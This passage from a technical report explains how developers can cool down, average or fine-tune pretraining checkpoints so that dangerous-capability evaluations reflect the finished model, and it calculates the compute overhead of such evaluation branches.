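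Dremov and colleagues looked into why some curves do better. They trained a 210-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens and cooled the same checkpoint along many curves over a further 0.7 billion. They repeated each cooldown with nine different orderings of the same data, averaged the weights of the resulting models, and split the loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)]-L(m^*)=\underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)]-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

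Here $m_i$ is the model from ordering $i$, $\bar m$ is the average model, and $m^*$ is a better reference model from a longer cooldown. Bias measures how far the models as a group are from $m^*$, and variance measures how much the random data order adds to a single model's loss. The table gives the learning rate along each curve, as a percentage of the trunk's rate, and the team's result.

| Curve | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Result |
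|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-x^2$ | 94 | 75 | 44 | Low bias, high variance |
| $1-x$ | 75 | 50 | 25 | More variance than the best curves |
| $0.7(1-x)$ | 53 | 35 | 18 | Among the best |
| $1-\sqrt{x}$ | 50 | 29 | 13 | Among the best |
| $0.1(1-x)$ | 8 | 5 | 3 | High bias, low variance |

A curve that keeps the learning rate high lets the model's parameters move further, but the final model then depends more on the order of the data. Cutting the rate at once gives consistent models whose parameters have not moved far enough. The two best curves are nearly the same, so the square root is not special. Variance between runs matters more in a probe than in ordinary training, because the developer will usually cool one branch and base a safety decision on it.

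The optimizer's settings mattered as much as the curve. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how far back those averages reach. When Dremov and colleagues raised them during the cooldown from 0.9 and 0.95 to about 0.97 and 0.985, the worst curve did about as well as the best curve at the standard values. Raising $\beta_2$ alone also helped. Larger batches improved the result only when the team left $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ unchanged, so that the averages covered more tokens. Starting the branch with a fresh optimizer state gave slightly worse results with the $1-\sqrt{x}$ curve. All these results concern loss; the team ran no benchmarks. A developer who plans such adjustments for the final cooldown should also make them in the probes, or the probes will understate the finished model's performance.

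Some theory helps explain the small difference between curves. Li, Wang and colleagues note that other groups favour the straight line, and they show that many curves reach the same rate of improvement as long as the learning rate does not fall too slowly at the very end. Near the end, $1-\sqrt{x}$ is almost a straight line, so by this measure it belongs in the same class as $1-x$. The final learning rate also matters little. In the pilot runs of Liu and colleagues, the length of the cooldown had a much larger effect than whether the rate ended at zero or at the minimum from their cosine schedule.

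### What the model reads while it cools

Cooling raises some scores and leaves others flat even when the data stay the same. Hägele and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the same web text throughout. When its cooldown began at 80 billion tokens, its scores rose on MMLU and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, but did not clearly rise on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Liu and colleagues also kept one data mixture throughout each training phase, and their scores jumped most on BBH, a reasoning set, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

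Neither team explains the pattern. One guess is that long answers benefit more because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step solution 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time completes it 44% of the time. If so, cooling would matter more for dangerous tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a network, than for multiple-choice questions about biology.

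Many developers change the data mixture during the cooldown. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a cooldown that drops the weaker web text and adds about 1.03 trillion tokens of code, 330 billion of mathematics and 930 billion of instruction data. These data include competitive programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job in several steps. If a probe of such a model kept the trunk's mixture, testers would get a model trained on much less of this material than the released one, and they could underestimate the skills that worry them.

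*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two released versions of a model with 1.9 billion parameters, both trained on 2.8 trillion tokens with the same schedule. The cooldown lasted 400 billion tokens and included instruction data for one version but only natural text for the other. The version with instruction data averaged 64.92 on six benchmarks, against 50.61 for the version without it. It scored 80.69 instead of 62.63 on HellaSwag, 28.20 instead of 12.59 on GSM8K, and 52.53 instead of 46.24 on MMLU. Part of this gain probably comes from familiarity with the question format, and the report itself describes instruction data as inflating benchmark scores. Even so, the 14-point gap in the average is far larger than any difference in the experiments on cooldown length or shape.

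The planned final mixture therefore gives a better picture of the released model, but it combines the effect of the new data with that of the falling learning rate. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small European model, credits a sharp drop in loss near the end of training to better data, which made up 30% of the mixture from that point. But the learning rate fell linearly to zero over the same 10% of training, and other teams see a similar drop when the data do not change. One run is not enough to separate the two effects. A poor choice of data can also hide the benefit of cooling. In *KletterMix* (2026), the average score of a German model with 600 million parameters rose from 38.3 to 39.4 after annealing on one corpus, but fell to 37.6 after annealing on another.

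Cooldown data can also affect hazard scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used an annealing mixture of about 50 billion tokens with extra scientific text, partly to raise the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The aim was a strong baseline for measuring the effect of filtering out such knowledge. The mixture also included text resembling instructions, to familiarize the model with the kind of task in the test. If a probe's mixture contains less biology than the final one, a developer could get a reassuringly low score, even unintentionally.

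To separate the effect of cooling from the effect of data, a developer can cool the same checkpoint twice, once on the trunk's mixture and once on the planned final mixture. The trunk serves as a control and needs no extra compute, provided that it keeps training on the same mixture. After the same number of steps as the branch, it has trained on the same amount of text, but at the full learning rate. The gap between the trunk and the branch on the same mixture is then the effect of cooling, and the gap between the two branches is the effect of data. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute an unrelated surge in benchmark scores during the cooldown to the falling learning rate, and the control guards against this error. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw such a surge midway through the constant-rate phase, for reasons they could not explain.

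For the safety decision, the branch trained on the final mixture is usually the one to test, because it is closer to what users will get and to what a thief could make from stolen weights. The developer should first remove anything that resembles the test questions from the mixture. The mixture in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, for example, contains paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. If the final mixture does not exist yet, the developer can use the best current candidate.

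The order of the text matters too. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when a 3.9-billion-parameter model continued training on new data, placing the important material about halfway through worked best. Dremov and colleagues found that the last batches of a cooldown have little effect on the model, because the learning rate is almost zero by then. A developer should spread specialised data through the branch instead of saving it for the end.

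### Branching from a cosine run

When a developer cools a copy of a cosine checkpoint early, the branch should start from the rate the trunk has reached. For a fork at a fraction $p$ of the planned run, the learning rate on the branch is then

$$\eta(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\,(1+\cos \pi p)\,f(x).$$

A fork at 40% of the run starts at 65% of the peak learning rate, a fork at 80% starts at about 10%, and a fork at 90% starts at 2%. Raising the rate back to its peak before the cooldown is usually a mistake. Hägele and colleagues observed that rewarming causes loss spikes from which training recovers slowly. A spike on the branch would not harm the trunk, but the branch would need extra steps to get back to where it started.

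The lower starting rate has an unclear effect on the length of cooldown needed. Under the formula of Li, Wang and colleagues, a checkpoint at 65% of the peak rate has accumulated less noise per step, but old noise also decays more slowly. Without an experiment showing which effect is larger, the developer has no good reason to use a shorter cooldown than on a constant-rate trunk.

In a late fork, the learning rate may be too low for the model to learn anything from new data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* offers this as the reason that annealing on mathematics training sets greatly helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but did not help the one with 405 billion. The larger model's rate fell from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is less than three batches. That model may also have had less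 to gain, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. To test a late cosine checkpoint with the final mixture, a developer would have to raise the rate somewhat and accept a longer branch. *Deep Ignorance* raised the rate in this way at the end of pretraining, for its 50 billion tokens of annealing.

Many cosine schedules stop at 10% of the peak learning rate, so their finished models have not cooled completely. Hägele and colleagues found that ending at a lower rate reduces the loss, although it also lowered the average benchmark score of their one-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, from 46.26 to 45.88. A branch cooled to zero may therefore predict text slightly better than the developer's finished model. If the developer wants to compare the two directly, both should end at the same learning rate.

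### A default recipe and the signs of a short cooldown

The following defaults are reasonable for a constant-rate trunk. The last column gives the largest run behind each of them.

| Choice | Default | Largest supporting run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10% of all steps up to the end of the branch; also try 20% at the first probe | 8.6 billion parameters, 6.3 trillion tokens, but only one length tried |
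| Curve | $1-\sqrt{x}$, falling to zero | 1 billion parameters, 460 billion tokens |
| Optimizer | Copy its state; use the settings planned for the final cooldown | 210 million parameters, 3.4 billion tokens |
| Data | Planned final mixture; add a branch on the trunk's mixture at the first probe | 1.9 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens |

In the worked example of a run with 50 billion active parameters, the first fourfold trigger fell at about step 667,000. For a 10% cooldown to end there, the developer would fork the run at step 600,000 and cool for 67,000 steps.

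All of this evidence comes from runs well below frontier scale. The run with 6.3 trillion tokens used about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the $10^{25}$ in the worked example. No developer appears to have published a comparison of cooldown lengths at that larger scale, so the 10% is an extrapolation. Cooldown length is also the setting where an error is most dangerous, because too short a cooldown makes the model look weaker than it is.

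The most direct way to check whether a cooldown over 10% of the steps is long enough is to compare it with one over 20%, with both branches ending at the same step and using the same data mixture. If the longer cooldown gives a clearly lower loss or higher scores, 10% was too short. The cooldown may also be too short if the loss gap between trunk and branch is smaller than in earlier probes at the same learning rate. A developer who has cooled two branches on different orderings of the data can also average their weights. If the averaged model has a much lower loss than either branch, a lot of noise remains.

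Benchmark scores that are still rising late in the cooldown are a more ambiguous sign. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw scores improve throughout their cooldown of 400 billion tokens, 14% of the run, but the new data may have caused this. A loss that falls until the last step is uninformative, because loss falls with the learning rate in any cooldown.

A branch that has cooled too quickly is hard to fix, because its learning rate is already at zero and raising the rate again risks a loss spike. The developer has to return to the trunk and start a longer cooldown from an earlier checkpoint, so it is worth keeping several checkpoints from before the fork until the test results are in.

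## Averaging checkpoints or fine-tuning directly instead of cooling down

Most of a branch's training compute goes into the cooldown, so a probe that skipped it would take almost no extra pretraining. A developer could average the weights of several trunk checkpoints, which requires no training, or fine-tune an uncooled checkpoint directly. Averaging gives a good estimate of what a short cooldown on the same data would produce. More surprisingly, in experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, uncooled models slightly outperformed cooled ones after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Neither result is strong enough to justify skipping the cooldown at a trigger, but both change what a developer should do around it.

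### Why an average resembles a cooled model

In the valley picture, checkpoints from a constant-rate trunk sit on opposite hillsides, and their average lies closer to the valley floor. *WSM*, a report from Ant Group's Ling Team on a method called Warmup-Stable and Merge, gives the algebra behind this. Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be consecutive checkpoints and $u_i$ the change in the weights between $\theta_{i-1}$ and $\theta_i$. If checkpoint $j$ gets weight $c_j$ in the average, and the weights add up to 1, then

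$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j.$$

A checkpoint contains only the changes made before it was saved, so later changes enter the average at reduced strength. Lowering the learning rate also shrinks later changes, so $w_i$, the fraction of change $i$ that the average keeps, acts like a learning rate expressed as a share of the trunk's. To imitate a particular cooldown curve, the developer takes the $w_i$ from the curve and computes the checkpoint weights as $c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}$, with $c_k=w_k$ and $c_0=1-w_1$.

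An equal average of four checkpoints keeps 75, 50 and 25% of the first, second and third changes between them, which matches the learning rate, as a percentage of its starting value, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a linear cooldown. To imitate a $1-\sqrt{x}$ cooldown, the weights from oldest to newest are about 50, 21, 16 and 13%. The oldest checkpoint gets the most weight because the learning rate in this schedule drops quickly at the start.

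The average imitates a cooldown over the steps that the checkpoints cover. In the worked example, the branch cooled from step 600,000 to step 667,000. An average of trunk checkpoints from those steps is ready as soon as the trunk reaches step 667,000, and the developer needs no second group of processors to train a branch. The main requirement is storage, because each copy of a model as large as Beam takes about a terabyte at two bytes per weight.

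The algebra does not prove that the two models are the same, because a real cooldown calculates each update from the cooling model's own position, while an average reuses updates that the trunk made at higher loss. The two agree exactly if the loss is quadratic, according to a reader's published notes on *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's experiments with models of 150 and 300 million parameters, a running average of a constant-rate run stayed close to cosine runs tuned separately for each length. The gap was up to roughly 0.1 in loss, which the reader estimated from a chart. That is accurate enough to follow progress but not to estimate effective compute, where a 2% error in loss can shift the result by half.

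### How close averages come to real cooldowns

Hägele and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging on a constant-rate run of a 210-million-parameter model. Averaging lowered the loss considerably, but a cooldown lowered it further. The best averaging windows covered at most 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens. Averages from a cosine run did better and largely matched completed shorter cosine runs. Averaging could therefore help a developer with a cosine trunk, where each cooldown branch starts from a different learning rate.

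The gap between averaging and cooling down was smaller in tests on larger models. *WSM* tested a model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, the paper compared a 100-billion-token cooldown with an equally weighted average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The scores matched closely each time. However, 100 billion tokens is about 5% of the run at 2 trillion and only 1% at 10 trillion, so the later averages may have matched cooldowns that were too short.

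In a separate experiment, which produced the same work's best-known result, the team trained two branches after 10.2 trillion tokens. Each used 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data, one with a falling learning rate and the other with a constant rate. The best cooled checkpoint averaged 62.67 across the benchmarks. An equal average of constant-rate checkpoints reached 63.95, and one weighted to imitate $1-\sqrt{x}$ reached 64.06. The comparison favored averaging, because the team tried several windows and reported the best checkpoint. More importantly for a probe, averaging saved no compute, because both branches trained on the same number of tokens.

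The same problem limits averaging in any probe. The trunk has not trained on the planned final mixture, so averaging its checkpoints cannot show what that mixture adds. In the published experiments, changing the data moved scores far more than changing the length of the cooldown did. To measure the effect of the new data, the developer has to train a branch on it, and could cool that branch down over the same number of tokens. Trunk averages can substitute only for a branch cooled down on the trunk's own mixture.

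Even there, averaged checkpoints may fall short of a long cooldown. *Nemotron 3 Super* averaged checkpoints throughout a run of 25 trillion tokens, over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. The best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points above the latest checkpoint on 12 benchmarks. It estimated that averaging could replace four cooldown runs totalling about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of pretraining compute. In a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, averages beat cooldowns of about 500 billion tokens but did not beat cooldowns of 1 or 1.5 trillion. The 10% cooldown in the worked example covers 1.3 trillion tokens, which is in the range where averaging had no advantage.

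*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same practice, with a 500-billion-token window in a run whose final cooldown lasted 5 trillion tokens. An average over a tenth of the cooldown's length is useful for tracking progress but is a weaker preview of the finished model.

Averaging can also make a model worse if the checkpoints are too far apart. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested averaging on models with up to 200 billion parameters. In a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6. But averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the latest checkpoint when a 13-billion-parameter model had trained on only 204 billion tokens, probably because the weights were still changing too quickly. Later in training, the best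 spacing was about 8 billion tokens for that model and about 80 billion for the larger one, so a spacing tuned on a small model would be wrong for a large one.

Averaging a handful of checkpoints is enough. In *WSM*, averages of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints from the same 80 billion tokens scored 62.77, 63.36, 63.78 and 63.63. *MaP* (2025), a study of how to evaluate models reliably during pretraining, found that averaging 4 to 8 checkpoints made most benchmark scores considerably steadier. Steadier scores help a safety team watching for a change, because a single trunk checkpoint can score high or low by chance.

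### Fine-tuning an uncooled checkpoint

Testers will fine-tune a probe before they test it, so the cooldown is only worth its compute if the benefit lasts through fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that it did not in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several learning-rate schedules, including one without a cooldown, called Warmup-Stable-Only. They then trained each model on examples of good answers to instructions, which is known as supervised fine-tuning.

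Before fine-tuning, the uncooled 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 above the best cooled model and an average benchmark score 0.8 points below the best. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best cooled model. The uncooled 1-billion-parameter model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead.

A second experiment was closer to a cooldown probe. The team took models trained at a constant learning rate and continued training them on a higher-quality mixture, either lowering the rate to zero or holding it constant. At 8 billion parameters, the cooled model scored 2.1 points higher than the uncooled one before fine-tuning and 2.5 points lower afterwards. At 1 billion, it went from 0.1 points ahead to 0.8 behind. When the team repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model with much more data (2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of the better mixture), the cooled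 model finished 1.9 points behind.

The likely reason is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. Yano and colleagues found that cooled models were two to three times as sharp as uncooled ones. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain why this would matter. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the original training data rises by approximately

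$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes its curvature. The same move therefore makes a sharper model forget more. In their experiment with a 60-million-parameter model, a cooldown over 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but one over 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting earlier material.

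Testing an uncooled checkpoint only by prompting understates the model's capabilities, but this evidence suggests that thorough fine-tuning may remove or reverse the error. The experiments don't settle whether this holds for dangerous capabilities. The models were small, most differences were one or two points, and neither team studied reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to teach models long tasks. Yano and colleagues also searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model separately, so a tester who reused settings tuned on a cooled model could easily miss the uncooled model's advantage.

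A second reason to fine-tune an uncooled checkpoint is that someone who steals weights from the trunk can do the same. The uncooled model therefore poses its own risk, regardless of what the finished model does. At a trigger, a cautious developer would fine-tune both the cooled branch and a trunk checkpoint and base the decision on the higher score. This requires a second round of fine-tuning and testing but no further pretraining.

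An averaged checkpoint is another good candidate for fine-tuning. In *WSM*, the averaged model still scored higher than the cooled-down model after both went through the same supervised fine-tuning (64.07 against 62.90).

### Predicting the loss without cooling

A developer can also estimate a cooled model's loss from a formula. The formula from Li, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, adds up the noise from every learning rate in the schedule. After fitting its terms to past runs, a developer can enter the learning rates of a planned cooldown and estimate the final loss. Yano and colleagues mention a similar law from Tissue and colleagues, which relates the loss to how the learning rate falls.

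A simpler method is to extrapolate from averaged checkpoints. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, study a later stage of training in which a model learns to use long documents. They hold the learning rate constant, average the last four checkpoints at each reading, and fit

$$\log P=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+C,$$

where $P$ is the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on words that depend on distant context, $D$ is the number of tokens in this stage, and $B$, $\beta$ and $C$ are fitted. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a fit to the first 16 billion tokens gave a reasonable estimate of the readings up to about 100 billion.

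This stage's tokens grew sixfold over the predicted stretch, but the model had already trained on 370 billion tokens before the stage began. Its total training therefore grew by about a fifth, far less than it would between two fourfold triggers. A broader version of the law, which also covers model size, fails when extrapolated much further. It predicts an impossible loss of zero for a model with 10 billion parameters and about 11 trillion tokens in each of its two stages. The team presents the law as valid only within the range it tested.

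Even an accurate prediction of the loss would not give a hazard score, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million concerns a dangerous subject, and the loss on those tokens falls by 1, which means the model is 2.7 times as likely to predict the right token. The overall loss would then fall by only 0.000001, which is too small to notice.

A lower loss does not guarantee higher scores, either. In *WSM*, the averaged model had a higher loss than the cooled one (0.697 against 0.675) but better benchmark scores. Yano and colleagues' uncooled models also had a higher loss than cooled ones but did better after fine-tuning. Laws of this kind describe pretraining, and Tissue and co-workers explicitly exclude post-training, where the data change. Testers look for hazards after post-training.

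Predictions are still useful for checking the branch. If its final loss is well above the predicted value, the cooldown was probably too short or something else went wrong, and the developer can catch the problem before spending weeks on tests.

### Combining averages with real cooldowns

Averages are cheap enough to test often, and real cooldowns are better evidence. A developer can use both in two tiers:

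| | Averaged checkpoints | Cooled branch |
|---|---|---|
| When | Each time the trunk's compute grows by 10% | At every trigger, or earlier if the averaged scores come close to the warning level |
| Model | Average of 4 to 10 trunk checkpoints | Branch cooled on the planned final mixture, plus an uncooled trunk checkpoint |
| Tests | Short fixed fine-tuning recipe and automated tests | Full elicitation and dangerous-capability tests |
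| Extra pretraining | None | One cooldown |

The 10% step is a suggestion, not an established figure. It gives 14 readings between consecutive fourfold triggers. In the 100-day example run, the readings would be about four days apart when the trigger arrives on day 40.

A high score from an averaged model can be a reason to run a cooldown early, but a low score should never be a reason to cancel one that is due. The averaged model hasn't been trained on the final data mixture and gets less thorough elicitation, so a low score may only mean that the test was weak.

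To calibrate the two tiers, the developer tests an averaged model at each trigger alongside the cooled branch, with the same fine-tuning and the same tests, and records the difference. The average should cover the same training steps as the cooldown. A single run provides few such pairs. Liu and colleagues, who cooled three branches in the first phase of training, could have collected three. Smaller models can supply more, and Qiao and colleagues made 25 such comparisons with a model of 245 million parameters (not counting its word embeddings). They measured agreement with the concordance coefficient

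$$R=\frac{2\,\sigma_{ca}}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2+(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}.$$

The subscripts $c$ and $a$ stand for the cooled and averaged models, $\mu$ is the mean of each group's results, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{ca}$ is the covariance between the two groups. The coefficient equals 1 only if every pair agrees exactly. An ordinary correlation would also equal 1 if the averaged models always scored five points too low, an error a safety team needs to know about.

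The averaged models agreed closely with the cooled ones, but this was an easier test than a probe would be, because the learning rate had already dropped to a tenth of its peak before the stage began. *Extra-Merge* (2026) cites earlier work showing that averaging helps most when the learning rate is high, so a correction measured at one rate may be wrong at another. The developer should check any correction from small models against the run's first real cooldown.

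Let $m$ be the averaged model's score, $b$ the mean amount by which cooled branches score higher, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $W$ the warning level. A reasonable rule is to start a cooldown early if

$$m+b+2s\ge W.$$

As a hypothetical example, if cooled branches score a mean of 3 points higher than the averaged model, with a standard deviation of 2, and the warning level is 50%, the developer starts a cooldown once the averaged model reaches 43%. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a model just below 43% has about a 2% chance of reaching the warning level after cooling. The margin should be wider if $s$ is estimated from only a few pairs.

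The margin is set to risk false alarms rather than misses because a missed hazard is much worse. A false alarm takes one extra cooldown and a round of testing, but after a miss, the trunk keeps training and its checkpoints stay under security meant for a less dangerous model. If a developer judges a miss to be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should start a cooldown whenever the chance of a warning-level result exceeds about 1%. Frequent false alarms also take up staff time, which was Anthropic's reason for lengthening its calendar interval in 2024. The scheduled cooldowns limit the damage from a miss, since the next one gives the developer another chance to detect the hazard.

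If an averaged model completes a dangerous task, the developer does not need to wait for a cooled branch to confirm the result. Anyone who holds the same few checkpoints can build that model without pretraining, so the developer should strengthen security before running the cooldown.

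## Calculating the compute overhead of the branches

The overhead of cooling a branch at every trigger is the extra training compute this uses, divided by the compute of the main run. It depends on how long each cooldown lasts and where the triggers fall. With 10% cooldowns and a run that ends at ten times the effective compute of the last evaluated model, a fourfold rule adds 4.4% and a twofold rule adds 15.6%. These percentages, like the others below, are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured.

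### From the length of a cooldown to its cost

A branch's compute follows from its cooldown ratio, $d=\varphi/(1-\varphi)$. Cooldown fractions $\varphi$ of 5, 10 and 20% give ratios of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.25. If the developer doubles the batch size for the cooldown and keeps the number of steps the same, $d$ doubles.

Let $C$ be the compute of the whole run, including the final cooldown that produces the released model, since the developer would train that anyway. If trigger $k$ falls after a fraction $p_k$ of the run, the trunk has used $p_kC$ by then, and the branch takes a further $d\,p_kC$. Adding up the $n$ branches and dividing by $C$ gives the overhead:

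$$O=d\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k=\frac{d}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{n}r^k=\frac{d}{G}\cdot\frac{r\,(r^n-1)}{r-1}.$$

The second step uses the earlier result that $p_k=r^k/G$ for a run that ends at $G$ times $E_0$, where $E_0$ is the effective compute of the last evaluated model. $O$ excludes the compute needed for elicitation and testing.

In the worked example, a model with 50 billion active parameters reaches the fourfold trigger at $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP. A branch with $d=0.111$ takes another $4.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 1.5 trillion tokens and 74,000 steps. The whole run takes $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the overhead is 4.4%.

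This branch forks at the trigger. A developer that wants the cooled model ready at the trigger has to fork earlier, and the cooldown then uses $\varphi\,p_kC$ of compute instead of $d\,p_kC$. That lowers the overhead in the example from 4.4% to 4.0%. The figures below are for a fork at the trigger, which uses slightly more compute.

### A run that ends at ten times the last model

For $G=10$, the trigger points add up to 1.4 under a twofold rule (20, 40 and 80% of the run), 0.4 under a fourfold rule and 0.6 under a sixfold rule. Multiplying these sums by $d$ gives the overhead as a percentage of the run's compute:

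| Cooldown fraction | Cooldown ratio | $r=2$ | $r=4$ | $r=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The sixfold rule uses more compute than the fourfold rule, although it is less cautious. Each rule produces one probe in this run, and a branch's compute is proportional to the compute the trunk has used by the fork. The sixfold probe forks after 1.5 times as much training, so its cooldown takes 1.5 times as much compute. For the same reason, the third probe under the twofold rule accounts for more than half of that rule's overhead.

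The table's 35% overhead for twofold triggers with a 20% cooldown is too high. The third trigger falls at 80% of the run, where the main run starts its own final cooldown. A separate branch from that point would repeat that cooldown step for step. If the developer uses the finished model as the third probe instead, the overhead falls to 15%.

Changing the endpoint of the run changes the results considerably. The next table keeps $d$ at 0.111 and varies $G$, again giving the overhead as a percentage:

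| Run ends at | $r=2$ | $r=4$ | $r=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3E_0$ | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $5E_0$ | 13.3 | 8.9 | 0 |
| $10E_0$ | 15.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| $20E_0$ | 16.7 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| $30E_0$ | 11.1 | 7.4 | 2.2 |

Under the fourfold rule, a run to $5E_0$ has twice the overhead of a run to $10E_0$. Both have one probe, at $4E_0$, but that probe comes 80% of the way through the shorter run. It is also less useful in the shorter run because the finished model follows soon after. A developer that releases several models a year may rarely exceed $4E_0$ in one run and so have no overhead under this rule, while one that waits a year between large runs could have a $G$ well above 10. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI computing trends, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled over the year between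 runs, as in Anthropic's illustration, $G$ would be 15 and the overhead under the fourfold rule would be 3.0%.

The calculations above assume that cooldowns lengthen in proportion to the run. The LLM-jp team instead cooled each of its three branches for the same number of tokens. The last branch became the finished model of that training phase, so the extra compute was two cooldowns of 210 billion tokens each in a run of 6.3 trillion, or 6.7%. This is a rare example of a team accepting an overhead this large, though the team ran the branches to follow the model's progress.

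If a developer made every branch's cooldown as long as the final one, at $d=0.111$, each branch would take 10% of the run's compute, and the overhead for $G=10$ would be 30% for the twofold rule and 10% for the fourfold and sixfold rules. Li, Wang and colleagues' theory suggests an intermediate schedule, in which the number of cooldown steps grows with the square root of the run's length. If this schedule matched the final cooldown at the end of the run, the overhead would be about 21%, 6.8% and 8.3% for ratios of 2, 4 and 6. Proportional cooldowns therefore use the least compute of these schemes, but they are safe only if a short cooldown is enough early in the run.

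### Long runs and the average overhead

The overhead jumps around because a small change in $G$ can add a trigger near the end or take one away. For a run that goes far beyond $E_0$, simple limits apply. Suppose that the last trigger falls at a fraction $x$ of the run. The one before it fell at $x/r$, the one before that at $x/r^2$, and so on. Treating the series as endless gives

$$O=d\left(x+\frac{x}{r}+\frac{x}{r^2}+\cdots\right)=d\,x\,\frac{r}{r-1}.$$

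In the lower case, the last trigger coincides with the end of the run and the final cooldown serves as the probe. The developer pays only for the earlier branches, at $1/r$, $1/r^2$ and so on, and the overhead is

$$O_{\text{low}}=\frac{d}{r-1}.$$

A run that stops just short of its next trigger has the same overhead, because its last branch forked at about $1/r$. In the upper case, the last trigger falls just before the end, so that $x$ is close to 1, and the developer pays for a separate branch anyway:

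$$O_{\text{high}}=\frac{d\,r}{r-1}.$$

For the average, assume that the run is equally likely to end at any point between two triggers on a logarithmic scale. The mean of $x$ between $1/r$ and 1 is then $(1-1/r)/\ln r$. Substituting it into the formula cancels the factor $r/(r-1)$ and leaves

$$O_{\text{avg}}=\frac{d}{\ln r}.$$

Each cell below gives the lower case, the average and the upper case, in percent.

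| Cooldown ratio | $r=2$ | $r=4$ | $r=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 5.3 / 7.6 / 10.5 | 1.8 / 3.8 / 7.0 | 1.1 / 2.9 / 6.3 |
| 0.111 | 11.1 / 16.0 / 22.2 | 3.7 / 8.0 / 14.8 | 2.2 / 6.2 / 13.3 |
| 0.25 | 25.0 / 36.1 / 50.0 | 8.3 / 18.0 / 33.3 | 5.0 / 14.0 / 30.0 |

On average, the sixfold rule has a lower overhead than the fourfold one, but only by about 2 percentage points with a 10% cooldown. Moving from a fourfold to a twofold rule exactly doubles the average overhead, because $\ln 4$ is twice $\ln 2$. The cooldown's length matters just as much. A twofold rule with 5% cooldowns has a slightly lower average overhead than a fourfold rule with 10% cooldowns, so a developer that could show that 5% is enough could test twice as often with the same compute.

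A sensible developer would never reach the upper limit, because a branch that forks during the last fraction $\varphi$ of the run duplicates the final cooldown. If the developer uses the final cooldown for those triggers instead, $\varphi$ replaces $d$ in the average and in both limits. At $\varphi=0.10$, the averages become 14.4%, 7.2% and 5.6%.

These formulas also include triggers below $E_0$, which an earlier model has already covered, so for a given $x$ they overstate the overhead by $d\,r/(G(r-1))$. This excess shrinks as $G$ grows. At $G=10$ and $d=0.111$, it is 2.2 percentage points for the twofold rule, 1.5 for the fourfold rule and 1.3 for the sixfold rule.

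### Equal spacing and separate training runs

Suppose the developer instead divides the run into ten equal intervals and cools a branch at the end of each of the first nine. The fractions 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 add up to 4.5, so with $d=0.111$ the overhead is 50%. For $m$ equal intervals it is

$$O=\frac{d\,(m-1)}{2}.$$

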